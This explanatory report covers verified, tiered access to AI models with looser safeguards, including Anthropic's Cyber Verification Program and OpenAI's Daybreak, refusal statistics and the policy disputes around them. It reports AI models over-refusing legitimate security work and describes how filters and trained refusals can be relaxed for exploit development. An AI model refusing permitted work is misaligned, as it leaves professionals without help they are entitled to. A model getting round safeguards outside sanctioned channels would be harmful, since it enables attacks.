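# Tiered and verified access to AI models with fewer safeguards

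## Safeguards and the customers who want fewer of them

Companies that sell access to large AI models limit what customers can do with them. Claude and ChatGPT will normally refuse to help someone break into a company's network, and someone who keeps trying may lose their account. The default safeguards are the limits that apply to any customer the developer has not specially approved. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, now relax some of these safeguards for customers who pass a check of who they are and what work they do. This is called verified access. There are often several access tiers, each with its own entry requirements and safeguards.

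Many of the examples here come from computer security because the two companies have published most about their programmes in that field. Government agencies have separate arrangements, and there are smaller schemes for the life sciences.

### Four layers of restriction

Different safeguards can block a request, and the distinction matters because a developer can loosen one and leave the rest alone. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's post about preparing its Astra model for release, lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and the detection and disruption of threats afterwards. The contract that every customer accepts is a fourth safeguard.

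A trained refusal is the model's own tendency to decline certain requests. The developer instils it during training, and it is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) says that OpenAI trains models to refuse requests such as stealing credentials.

System-level safeguards are filters outside the model that screen requests and answers and can block them. Developers also call them classifiers. Some check the text, while others check the model's internal activity as it works, a method OpenAI added with GPT-5.6. Customers can sometimes tell a filter from a trained refusal by what appears on the screen. In OpenAI's published examples, the filter produces a notice that the chat was flagged, while a trained refusal is a reply written by the model that may offer something safer.

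A usage policy sets out what customers may do but does not itself block anything. Its rules often depend on facts that a filter cannot detect. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for instance, bans exploiting flaws in a computer system without the owner's authorisation, but explicitly allows security research on systems that the customer owns or has permission to test. A professional tester can therefore follow every rule and still be blocked by the filter. Anthropic acknowledges that a block does not by itself mean that the customer has violated the policy.

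Monitoring works over a longer period, so it can catch patterns that no single request would reveal. Staff and automated systems look for signs of misuse, and if Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer, slow or limit their use, or suspend or close the account. Monitoring depends on records, so Anthropic generally requires members of its security programme to let it store their data.

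### What a developer can change for one customer

The filter is the easiest layer to adjust because it runs separately from the model, so a developer can change the setting for one account while everyone uses the same model. In Anthropic's verified-access programme for security work, the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), an administrator at a large customer can turn on the looser setting for just one team, according to the company's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

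Trained refusals are harder to change than filters because they are part of the model itself. To remove them reliably, the developer has to train a permissive model, a version that refuses fewer requests in one field, and then control who can use it. OpenAI's cyber-defence programme, Daybreak, has one tier (Blue) that removes the filters from a general model and another (Red) that supplies specially trained security models.

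*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a test that separates the two layers fairly well. OpenAI measured how often each model completed requests for advanced security work, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with every safeguard in place and 2.0% with the filters removed. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the permissive model, completed 95.0%.

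The filter therefore made almost no difference on these requests, because the model would have declined them anyway. This result can't be generalized to all requests, since OpenAI built the test around high-risk ones, where trained refusals should have the strongest effect. OpenAI said in the same post that its filters can block legitimate defensive work, so removing the filter may be enough for a customer whose work is more routine.

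A developer can grant one customer a usage-policy exception, a contract term that permits something the public rules forbid. Anthropic reserves the right to write such terms for certain government customers if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. Members of its security programme, the CVP, get looser filters instead. The usage policy still applies to them in full, and the model itself may still refuse some requests.

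Providers could in principle relax monitoring too, and some customers with confidential material would like that. The security programmes have mostly done the opposite, monitoring users more closely in return for looser filters. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reported that OpenAI's newest security model comes with extra monitoring and more frequent check-ins with the company when a user requests high-risk actions.

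### Why the request alone does not settle the matter

Much of the difficulty comes from dual-use work, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Suppose a software supplier announces a flaw in its product and releases a patch. A company's security team installs the patch and wants to confirm that nobody can still exploit the flaw. The most direct check is to try a working attack on the company's own system. The same attack would succeed against any organisation that had not yet installed the patch.

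*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) shows how OpenAI's models handled almost the same case, involving a real flaw in a common web-development tool. Under default safeguards, either the filter flagged the request or the model declined and offered substitutes, such as a scanner to find affected versions. For a verified user, GPT-5.5 wrote the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable test server to run it on. When the next request was to try the attack on a live internet address, GPT-5.5 declined even for the verified user, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, the permissive version, went ahead.

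This example makes the layers harder to separate. OpenAI described the benefit of verification as fewer refusals caused by classifiers, but the default model sometimes declined in its own words, with no filter involved, and the same model complied once the user was verified. The model presumably receives some signal about the user's status, though OpenAI did not explain the mechanism.

The live address is the harder part of the case. It might have belonged to the security team or to a stranger, and the request would have read the same. OpenAI had made this point in February about a much milder instruction, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone planning to fix the code or to break into a system. A better filter would not help much here, though it would help with requests whose wording reveals their purpose. The decision depends on who is asking and who owns the system,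 and those facts are outside the conversation. Verified access is an attempt to collect some of them beforehand.

### Who asks for fewer restrictions

Security professionals complain that AI models refuse too much of their ordinary work. In August 2026, the Axios article *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Even OpenAI's earlier permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3% of the requests in the company's test, and researchers had complained to OpenAI of persistent refusals. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said that the later version took less than a day on problems where earlier models had made no progress in weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI chose that testimonial for a product launch, and Atkinson credited better reasoning as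 well as fewer refusals, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the looser safeguards.

Anthropic admits large security departments to this group, along with volunteers who maintain open-source software, independent researchers, and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws. These smaller applicants may have a strong case for access but little paperwork to prove it.

Military and intelligence agencies want some things that a security firm would not. Anthropic built Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers, after hearing that those customers needed models that refuse less often when handling classified material. These customers also needed models that better understand intelligence documents and particular languages, which requires greater ability rather than fewer safeguards. Agencies may also have legal powers that ordinary customers lack,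 so they may want to use models for lawful work that the public usage policy forbids. How far a developer should accommodate them is contested. Tom's Hardware reported that in 2026 the US Defense Department sought looser terms than Anthropic would accept, and that the company kept two limits, on mass surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons.

For businesses and laboratories in sensitive fields, the problem looks more like the security one. A laboratory may need help with an experiment on a virus, and some of the same knowledge could help someone trying to cause an outbreak. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program for customers whose work its filters would otherwise obstruct. OpenAI has a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind-6. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), a supplement to its report on the model's tests and risks, covers evaluations of medicinal chemistry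 and genomics, tests of virology troubleshooting and knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and trust-based access. Other businesses want permission to build the looser models into what they sell. OpenAI now allows this for companies including IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike, which puts another set of customers between the developer and the eventual use.

Adults who want fewer content limits may be looking for sexually explicit fiction or erotic chat, neither of which is dual-use in the way that attack code is. The developer mainly has to establish whether the user is an adult and decide whether to offer such material at all. Anthropic bans sexually explicit content for all users, and the verification programmes named in its policy cover security and the life sciences, so proof of age would not give users access to it.

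### One setting, a looser default, or separate tiers

A developer that hears from all these groups could still keep one setting for everyone, but a strict setting would hinder people with legitimate work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one security evaluation, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presented this as an improvement, since the test concerned inappropriate requests. The test did not measure how often Astra refuses legitimate requests, which would take a second test made up of legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

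The developer could instead loosen the default safeguards for everyone. This would help all defenders, including the volunteer with no certificates, without requiring them to fill in a form, but it would also help attackers. How much it would help attackers depends partly on what they can get elsewhere. OpenAI argued in February that many capable models would soon be widely available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters or monitoring. If that is right, a strict default on one company's product may hamper defenders more than attackers. OpenAI concluded that defenders should get the strongest tools first, rather than that the default should be loosened for everyone.

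For security work, Anthropic and OpenAI have both compromised by offering separate tiers, with strict safeguards by default and looser ones for approved customers. Anthropic said in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", although customers can still use those models for routine jobs such as reviewing code and patching known problems. Under this arrangement, the developer must decide which customers to trust and revisit those decisions as staff change and accounts change hands. OpenAI has said that it expects to broaden access as its verification and monitoring improve, so the present boundaries are probably not permanent.

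### A short chronology

- June 2024: Anthropic, in *Expanding access to Claude for government*, announced contractual exceptions for selected agencies, which allowed legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its restrictions on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations stayed in place.
- June 2025: Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, by then already in use at agencies that work with classified information.
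- February 2026: OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model. In August it reorganised the scheme into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.
- October 2026: Anthropic replaced the single level of access in its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers and added its Mythos models.
- November 2026: OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, initially for a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. In May the company had described GPT-5.5-Cyber as mainly more permissive than the general model, with no significant increase in ability intended. It said that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks even where Astra does not refuse, so approval now brings a more capable model as well as a more permissive one.

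## Three views of dividing customers by trust

OpenAI and Anthropic defend their programmes in much the same way, by arguing that a developer that knows who its customers are can let defenders work without loosening the safeguards for everyone else. Some critics think private exceptions make the public rules meaningless. Others think an AI company should not be the one to decide whom to trust, although they disagree sharply about who should.

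### Check the customer and keep the default strict

Anthropic briefly argued for this approach when it expanded the CVP in October 2026. Because security work is dual-use, the company puts conservative safeguards on its public models to limit the harm attackers can do. But defenders need the most capable tools, so Anthropic reduces blocking for those it has vetted.

OpenAI set out a fuller version in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026), while it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It argues that the danger depends on the model, the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy, and the level of access. A company can therefore offer a general model widely, with safeguards, and reserve the riskier abilities for people who accept stronger checks and let the company see more of what they are doing.

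OpenAI's argument is partly about fairness. The company wants to publish clear criteria, such as proof of identity, that legitimate users of any size can try to meet, and to automate the checking over time, rather than "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) summarized the company's position: the tools should reach defenders broadly, but "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

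OpenAI, in its cybersecurity action plan, again expects advanced capability to spread. If it does, defenders will have better tools than most attackers for only a limited time, and a developer that blocks everyone equally wastes that time.

The best evidence that defenders can use the time well comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let organisations that secure critical software use its Mythos models. According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. Over 33,000 of the flaws carry one of the top two severity ratings, critical or high. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times larger, because it surveyed only a limited number of partners.

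Even if the fivefold estimate is too high, that is still a great many serious flaws. But the tally is limited as evidence for verified access, because it counts flaws found rather than flaws repaired and doesn't show what the same teams would have found with a public model. Glasswing partners also got a more capable model, so it is hard to tell how much the looser safeguards contributed.

OpenAI's appeal to objective criteria also works better for the lower tiers than the higher ones. Anthropic aims to decide applications for its lowest tier, Defense Access, within two days. It sets no target for the highest, Specialized Access, because it reviews every applicant in depth with the US government. OpenAI likewise started its first permissive security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, with a limited release to vendors, organisations and researchers that it had vetted. An identity check can establish that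 an applicant is a real company, but someone still has to judge whether that company should have a model that helps it attack a power grid, even with the operator's permission.

### An invented example

The following invented numbers illustrate why a developer might want two filter settings and what the arrangement depends on.

Suppose a developer receives 10,000 security requests, of which 9,900 are legitimate and 100 are malicious. A strict filter blocks 60% of the legitimate requests and 95% of the malicious ones. A loose filter blocks 5% of the legitimate requests and 50% of the malicious ones. The developer can apply the same filter to everyone, or apply the loose one only to verified users, who send half of the legitimate requests and a few of the malicious ones.

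| Arrangement | Legitimate requests blocked | Malicious requests that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter for everyone | 5,940 | 5 |
| Loose filter for everyone | 495 | 50 |
| Loose filter for verified users only, who send 2 malicious requests | about 3,218 | about 6 |
| Loose filter for verified users only, who send 20 malicious requests | about 3,218 | 14 |

In the third row, verified users send 4,950 legitimate requests, and the loose filter blocks 5% of them, or about 248. Everyone else sends the other 4,950, and the strict filter blocks 60%, or 2,970. One of the two malicious requests from verified users passes the loose filter, and about five of the 98 from everyone else pass the strict one.

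Compared with a strict filter for everyone, this lets through about 2,700 more legitimate requests and roughly one more malicious request. Loosening the filter for everyone lets through twice as many extra legitimate requests, 5,445, but also 45 more malicious ones. The first approach therefore allows about 3,000 extra legitimate requests for each extra malicious one, compared with 121 for the second. OpenAI and Anthropic's argument rests mainly on this difference.

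The advantage shrinks as attackers get verified. A malicious request has a 5% chance of passing the strict filter and a 50% chance of passing the loose one, so moving one from strict to loose adds 0.45 to the expected number that pass. If verified users send *m* of the 100 malicious requests, the expected number that pass is 5 + 0.45*m*. With *m* at 20, 14 pass. With *m* at 50, verified users send half of the malicious requests and half of the legitimate ones, so the identity check does no better than choosing users at random, and the developer is back to freeing 121 legitimate requests for each extra malicious one.

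The example treats every malicious request as equally harmful, which favors verified access. A request that gets past the loosest tier may reach a model that is better at carrying out attacks, and one success there could do more harm than several elsewhere. The example also holds *m* fixed, but attackers have a reason to acquire verified accounts if they know those accounts get a looser filter. Finally, it covers only filters. Trained refusals would change the totals, and measured refusal rates vary widely with the model and the kind of request.

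### Exceptions outside the public rules

An outsider with an ordinary account could not tell the last two rows of that table apart, because the strict filter would stop 95% of the outsider's malicious test requests whether verified users were sending 2 malicious requests or 20. Critics of private exceptions worry about this gap between what the public can test and what the developer supplies. They have written mostly about government contracts, so applying their arguments to the security programmes takes some extrapolation.

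The policy-tracking site ConductAtlas points out in *Government Customer Contract Carve-Out* that Anthropic calls its rules for all users Universal Usage Standards, but it alone judges when an exception for a government customer is safe enough. A government agency could therefore have permission to do something that would get a private user suspended. Anthropic discloses in its public policy that such exceptions are possible, but the policy's wording would not change when Anthropic granted one.

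OpenAI's agreement with the US Defense Department in February 2026 gave critics a concrete example. OpenAI said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, but it released only extracts from the contract. When someone on X pressed Katrina Mulligan, the company's national security chief, she replied, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

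Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, called this approach "bizarre" in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) and said only releasing the contract would clarify matters. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, did not believe the contract contained a term OpenAI had described that would keep its services from military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency. Carson co-founded a political fundraising group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not a neutral judge of a rival's deal. Rozenshtein's point about releasing the contract holds whatever one thinks of either company.

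The Intercept also noted that OpenAI once banned the use of its technology for warfare, then removed the ban from its terms of service without announcing it. Anyone with a copy of the old terms could spot that change, but outsiders have no earlier version to compare when a company amends a private contract.

Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, calls the wider pattern "regulation by contract". In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) explains that statutes come with public deliberation and some durability, while these agreements bind only the parties that signed them. In a related paper, Tillipman (2026) puts more of the blame on the government. She argues that the larger failure is its inability to secure adequate transparency and audit rights when it buys commercial AI, which leaves it, like the public, with too little information.

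The critics also predict that exceptions will multiply. *From oversight to coercion*, an essay on the website 560 The Answer, describes "an accumulation of collective, incremental compromises" that shift the meaning of safety away from the public and toward the state. This can happen without any company deciding to abandon safety. Tillipman quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing the competitive pressure at a staff meeting. Altman expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to tell the government, in effect, "We'll do whatever you want."

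The security tiers have multiplied. OpenAI announced four permissive security models between April and November 2026, from GPT-5.4-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) reported OpenAI's August split into two tiers. Anthropic went from one level to three in October. But growth alone is weak evidence of commercial pressure, because both companies said from the start that they wanted to reach more defenders. Stronger evidence would be a developer relaxing an entry requirement or dropping a prohibition after a large customer objected.

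Anthropic's dealings with the US government are evidence against the prediction. Semafor reported that the company had turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement because it would not make exceptions for tasks such as surveillance of US citizens. In 2026, it refused the Defense Department's terms despite having an agreement worth up to $200 million. A critic could answer that OpenAI announced its own deal hours after the government moved to punish Anthropic, so one company's refusal may protect that company's rules without doing much to limit what the government can buy.

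The sharpest form of the charge concerns reputation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says that Anthropic has marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" while paying too little attention to the harm its current products can do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, says a company cannot reassure the public about human rights while seeking revenue from government surveillance, and it accuses OpenAI and other consumer-facing companies of "marketing double-speak" for doing both.

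Claude Gov is a milder example of a company with a reputation for strictness offering a looser product. Anthropic built these models to refuse less, and TechRadar reported the company's statement that they had undergone the same rigorous safety testing as its other models. That can be true, but the same tests can produce different results for different models, so a reader would be wrong to conclude that Claude Gov behaves like the public Claude. Anthropic did disclose the difference, which makes this a poor example of deception.

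The secrecy charge is weaker against the security programmes than against the military contracts. Anthropic publishes what each tier allows and lists activities it bans in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference. Anyone can read those rules and object to them. But outsiders can't learn from the rules how many accounts have looser access, or how often their users break the rules.

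### Lawful use as the government's decision

Some critics would say that a developer shouldn't be the one to decide which customers to trust, even if it published everything and sorted them perfectly. The US Defense Department takes this position about its own use of AI.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services within 180 days. This language removes any supplier restriction that goes beyond the law. He also told officials to use models whose suppliers' usage policies would not interfere with lawful military work. Tillipman thinks this instruction applies to the models' filters and trained refusals as well as the contract. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's civilian purchasing, has since proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies.

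The administration accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", Tech Policy Press reports. Its underlying argument, which is better than the heated rhetoric, is that voters can remove a government that misuses its powers and courts can restrain it, but neither has much control over a company's usage policy. If Congress has authorised an intelligence programme, a supplier that blocks it has in practice overruled Congress.

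Officials also told Semafor they feared that Anthropic was enforcing its policies selectively, for political reasons, and using vague terms that it could interpret broadly. These officials were anonymous and involved in the dispute, which makes their account less reliable, but a customer can want predictable rules without suspecting bad faith. Military planners have the further worry that a supplier might disable the system in the middle of an operation. Tillipman believes the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed that risk.

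An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reverses the politics by raising the question of whether a future president should be able to drop xAI if the company refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Most people who sided with Anthropic would presumably say yes, but that supports only a government's right to choose another supplier, which is narrower than the right in dispute. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who rejects the charge that Anthropic's refusal was anti-democratic, stresses that Hegseth went further than ending the contract and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". That label bars Anthropic from federal contracts and can cut it off from other firms that do business with the government. A federal court temporarily blocked the department's punitive measures in late March, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*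 (2026).

Anthropic also argued that current AI systems are too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons, a reason that does not rest on law or democracy. A manufacturer usually knows more than the buyer about how its product fails, and refusing to sell the product for a use where it expects failure is different from claiming a veto over policy. This argument supports the limit on weapons better than the limit on surveillance, since a model could be quite reliable at surveillance.

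The word "lawful" is the harder problem for the Defense Department's position. EFF argues that the government has long interpreted the law loosely enough to permit mass surveillance, and has then fought to keep courts from reviewing it. Tillipman argues that when a use is disputed, the government is the first to interpret the law and often the only one. A contractor can object, but any remedy is likely to come months or years after the event.

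EFF and Tillipman both accept the department's premise that a private company lacks the authority to settle these questions, but deny that the authority therefore passes to the department. EFF objects to leaving civil liberties in the hands of a few people, "whether CEOs or Pentagon officials", and Tillipman wants answers from Congress and the courts. This seems to be the strongest version of the view. But someone still has to choose the filter's setting until Congress acts, and the view offers a developer little guidance on how to do so.

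### Defenders who do not get in

Security experts object that capable defenders cannot get approved, or cannot get the model at all. This differs from the Defense Department's complaint, which is about what an approved customer may do. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between access for governments, for independent evaluators who test a model's safety, and for defenders who use it in their work.

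Their best-known complaint was about the government acting as gatekeeper. In June 2026, Anthropic took two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a directive from President Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them. OpenAI then restricted the release of its Sol model at the administration's request, as described in the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones.

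If Stamos is right, restricting such a model takes a tool away from defenders but hardly hinders attackers, because they can use a substitute. He is also chief product officer of an AI security company, which gives him a commercial interest in wide access. His argument was about Fable, which Anthropic had pitched as the safer version of Mythos, and it does not easily apply to a specialised model like GPT-6 Cyber. The argument from substitutes weakens the more a restricted model outperforms everything on the open market. Fable did come back, and by October Anthropic was listing a later version among its generally available models.

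The complaint against the companies' own access restrictions is that they could leave smaller defenders without enough help. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026), a software developer and teacher, accepts that restricting the model is a practical response to dual-use capability and welcomes the head start it gives. But large companies build their products on open-source software, whose maintainers often have no security budget. O'Shei fears that vetted firms will secure their own systems while independent maintainers face a wave of automated attacks without comparable help.

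Anthropic's entry rules partly address this. Individuals such as open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access with an ordinary paid subscription. Only organisations can apply for the higher tiers, which cover exploit development and authorised penetration testing (simulated attacks on a client's systems). Small testing firms can apply, but those without a recognised accreditation or similar proof need at least a year of business registration, two testers with offensive security certifications and a recent piece of client evidence. A talented researcher who works alone could not meet these requirements without changing how they work.

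These requirements are meant to stop a stranger with a convincing story, but they can also keep out legitimate users. In the invented example, if verified users send only a tenth of the legitimate requests instead of half, the number of legitimate requests blocked rises from about 3,218 to about 5,396, which is not much better than the 5,940 under a strict filter for everyone. A programme that admits only a few well-documented firms can have excellent security and still give most defenders no more access than they had before.

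In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for people who protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). The money addresses O'Shei's point about budgets, at least for those who qualify, but does less for people kept out by paperwork.

The two groups who say that developers should not decide might not like each other's remedy. Letting the government decide would satisfy the Defense Department but alarm Stamos, who was objecting to exactly that. The federal government would also need better rules than it has now. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the federal scheme for "trusted partners", who get early access to advanced models, has no published criteria. OpenAI prefers objective tests in an attempt to avoid giving anyone this much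 discretion, but Anthropic still reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### Four questions of fact

Measurement can't settle whether a company or an elected government should make the final decision on surveillance, but much of the rest of the disagreement depends on four questions that evidence can help answer.

1. Do ordinary users' safeguards stay strict? OpenAI and Anthropic justify looser tiers partly by saying that they protect the default. If the default loosens anyway, that justification fails. If it becomes so strict that routine work needs approval, the people whom the programmes exclude lose more than they would have without them.

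2. Does the looser access stay with the people whom the developer checked? In the invented example, this determines whether 6 malicious requests pass or 14. Stolen accounts, careless colleagues and products that resell access could all raise the number, and so could a verified user who turns out to be an attacker.

3. Do special versions satisfy the customers who ask for them? If an agency or a laboratory gets a version suited to its work and stops there, separate tiers may be a stable compromise. If each concession leads to a demand for the next, the critics of private exceptions have the better forecast. The Defense Department's position suggests a further possibility, that some customers object to the developer setting any limits at all.

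4. What can outsiders see? Someone who trusts the developers may be content with published rules and a test of the public model. The critics want to know what the exceptions permit, who has them and what happens when a customer breaks the terms, and they want someone other than the developer or the customer to be able to check.

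## What verified security users get that others do not

Anthropic and OpenAI sort security work into similar categories, ranging from routine defence to authorised attacks, but approval changes different parts of their safeguards. Anthropic loosens its filters by degrees, while OpenAI changes the filters in its lower tier and the model in its higher one.

| Tier | Main kinds of work | What changes |
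|---|---|---|
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, detecting attacks, confirming reported flaws | Looser filters |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Authorised penetration testing, imitating real attackers, developing exploits and offensive tools | Looser filters, covering offensive work |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | The loosest filters |
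| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | No filters on a general model |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Authorised vulnerability research, exploit validation, security testing | Models trained to refuse less |

Anthropic's approved customers can also use Mythos, a line of models that it keeps off general sale.

### What happens without approval

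Customers without approval can still do routine work, such as sorting through security alerts. Requests closer to an attack are likely to trigger a filter, but the filter doesn't always end the conversation.

The German security blogger van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, described one such interruption. A filter flagged van de Meer's coding session with Claude Opus 5.5 as cyber-related and stopped the answer partway through the session. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead. Anthropic explained the switch in an on-screen notice and admitted that the stronger safeguards on Opus 5.5 sometimes flag work unrelated to security. According to van de Meer, who cites Anthropic's documentation, the filters check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so a customer can trigger one without typing anything suspicious.

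This fallback makes it harder to say what unapproved customers lose. The older model may explain a log file well enough that they lose very little, but it could miss a subtle flaw in a large program that the stronger model would find. One blogger's experience isn't enough to show how often either happens, though van de Meer wanted the stronger model enough to apply to the CVP that same day.

### Anthropic's three tiers

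Until October, Anthropic gave access to Mythos through Project Glasswing and relaxed the filters on certain Opus and Sonnet models through a separate program, the CVP. The new CVP combines the two. According to Anthropic, every tier now includes Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and the company plans to add new models as they come out. Higher tiers have looser filters on the same models.

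An electricity company might use all three tiers. Its security staff could use Defense Access to study malware found on an office computer. Its own team of authorised attackers, if it has one, could use Red Team Access to try to break into the office network. Testing the systems that control the grid would come under Specialized Access.

Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure, and running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for the highest tier. Applicants for Specialized Access have to describe what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 users and Specialized Access at 25, while Defense Access has no default limit.

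The boundary between Defense Access and Red Team Access is probably the hardest to draw. Defense Access covers "vulnerability triage and validation", while exploit development requires Red Team Access. But the most convincing way to validate a flaw is often to exploit it, as when the security team checks its own patch. Someone with Defense Access who asks Claude to confirm a flaw may therefore need much the same code as a penetration tester. Anthropic presumably draws the line somewhere between a minimal demonstration and a reliable attack tool, but it doesn't say where, so customers will have to learn from which requests are blocked.

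All three tiers mainly change the filters. When Anthropic announced the programme, it offered qualifying professionals "reduced blocking classifiers". It warns that the filters may still block their requests, and the model itself may still refuse them, even for work their tier allows. The tier descriptions therefore indicate what Anthropic intends to permit, but customers can't count on getting all of it.

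It is unclear how loosening the filters can be enough for Red Team Access. OpenAI found that its general model declined nearly all advanced security requests with the filters off. If Claude were trained to refuse as much, looser filters would do little for someone developing exploits. Claude may decline less of this work by itself, so that the filters do most of the blocking for the public, or approval may also change how the model responds. Anthropic gives no completion rates in its description of the tiers, so it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

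At every level, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference, mass destruction of data or devices, damage in the physical world, and any request with stated malicious intent. The ban on physical damage matters most for Specialized Access, where a tester may need to show that an intruder could reach the controls of a power grid. Presumably the tester may find a route to the controls but not use it to cut the power.

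The ban on stated malicious intent is easy to enforce because the evidence is in the request, but it will catch only attackers careless enough to reveal their plans.

Approval for security work doesn't carry over to other fields. A hospital's security team with Red Team Access would be subject to the same biology filters as any other customer.

Approval also does not automatically cover work for clients. By default, customers may use their looser access only on their own organisation's code, products and infrastructure, or for independent bug bounty research. A penetration-testing firm therefore needs a second approval to use Claude in its main business. The usual route is a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products whose users can't direct the model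 or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic sells ordinary customers Fable, the public counterpart of Mythos, with filters that block most security work. It offers Mythos to security professionals through the CVP.

The company gives the Fable and Mythos lines matching version numbers and applies the same usage rules to both. On the Max and Ultra subscriptions, for example, the two lines share one allowance of up to half the customer's weekly limit.

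A customer newly approved for the CVP who has been using Opus 5.5 can keep using it with looser filters. One who has been using Fable 5.1 would switch to Mythos 5.1, because the CVP does not include Fable.

The matching numbers and shared allowance are consistent with Mythos being Fable with looser filters, but also with Anthropic having trained two separate models. If there is only one underlying model, a gap between Fable and Mythos on a security test mostly measures the filters. If there are two, the gap could also reflect differences in skill or in trained refusals, and the comparison would be much weaker evidence of what approval does.

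Adding Mythos to the CVP widened access to it considerably. Under Glasswing, only organisations that secure the most critical software could use it. Six months later, an open-source maintainer working alone could apply to use it under Defense Access, although Pro subscribers have to buy usage credits for it. This gives some help to the small defenders O'Shei worried about, if they can afford the credits, but they still can't get the filter settings that penetration testers get.

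### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI also began by loosening its filters. In May 2026, it offered three levels of access: GPT-5.5 with default safeguards, the same model with fewer filter blocks for verified defenders, and a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. Verification reduced blocks on work such as analysing malware, reverse engineering software and checking patches. OpenAI said its safeguards would still block credential theft, malware deployment, attacks on other people's systems, and techniques for hiding in a system or keeping access to it.

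OpenAI went further in its August reorganisation, saying that Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards. But elsewhere in the same post it described Blue as providing "safeguards tailored to authorized defensive security work", which sounds more like a filter with different settings. The two descriptions are compatible if "safeguards" includes the monitoring, account checks and restrictions on use that remain in place, but they leave it unclear to prospective customers whether any filter is left.

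Blue does not change the model's training, so even without filters, GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses some highly dual-use requests, such as penetration testing of live systems. Red is for customers whose authorised work repeatedly triggers those refusals. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue. OpenAI's tiers differ from Anthropic's in that a customer who moves from Blue to Red changes models.

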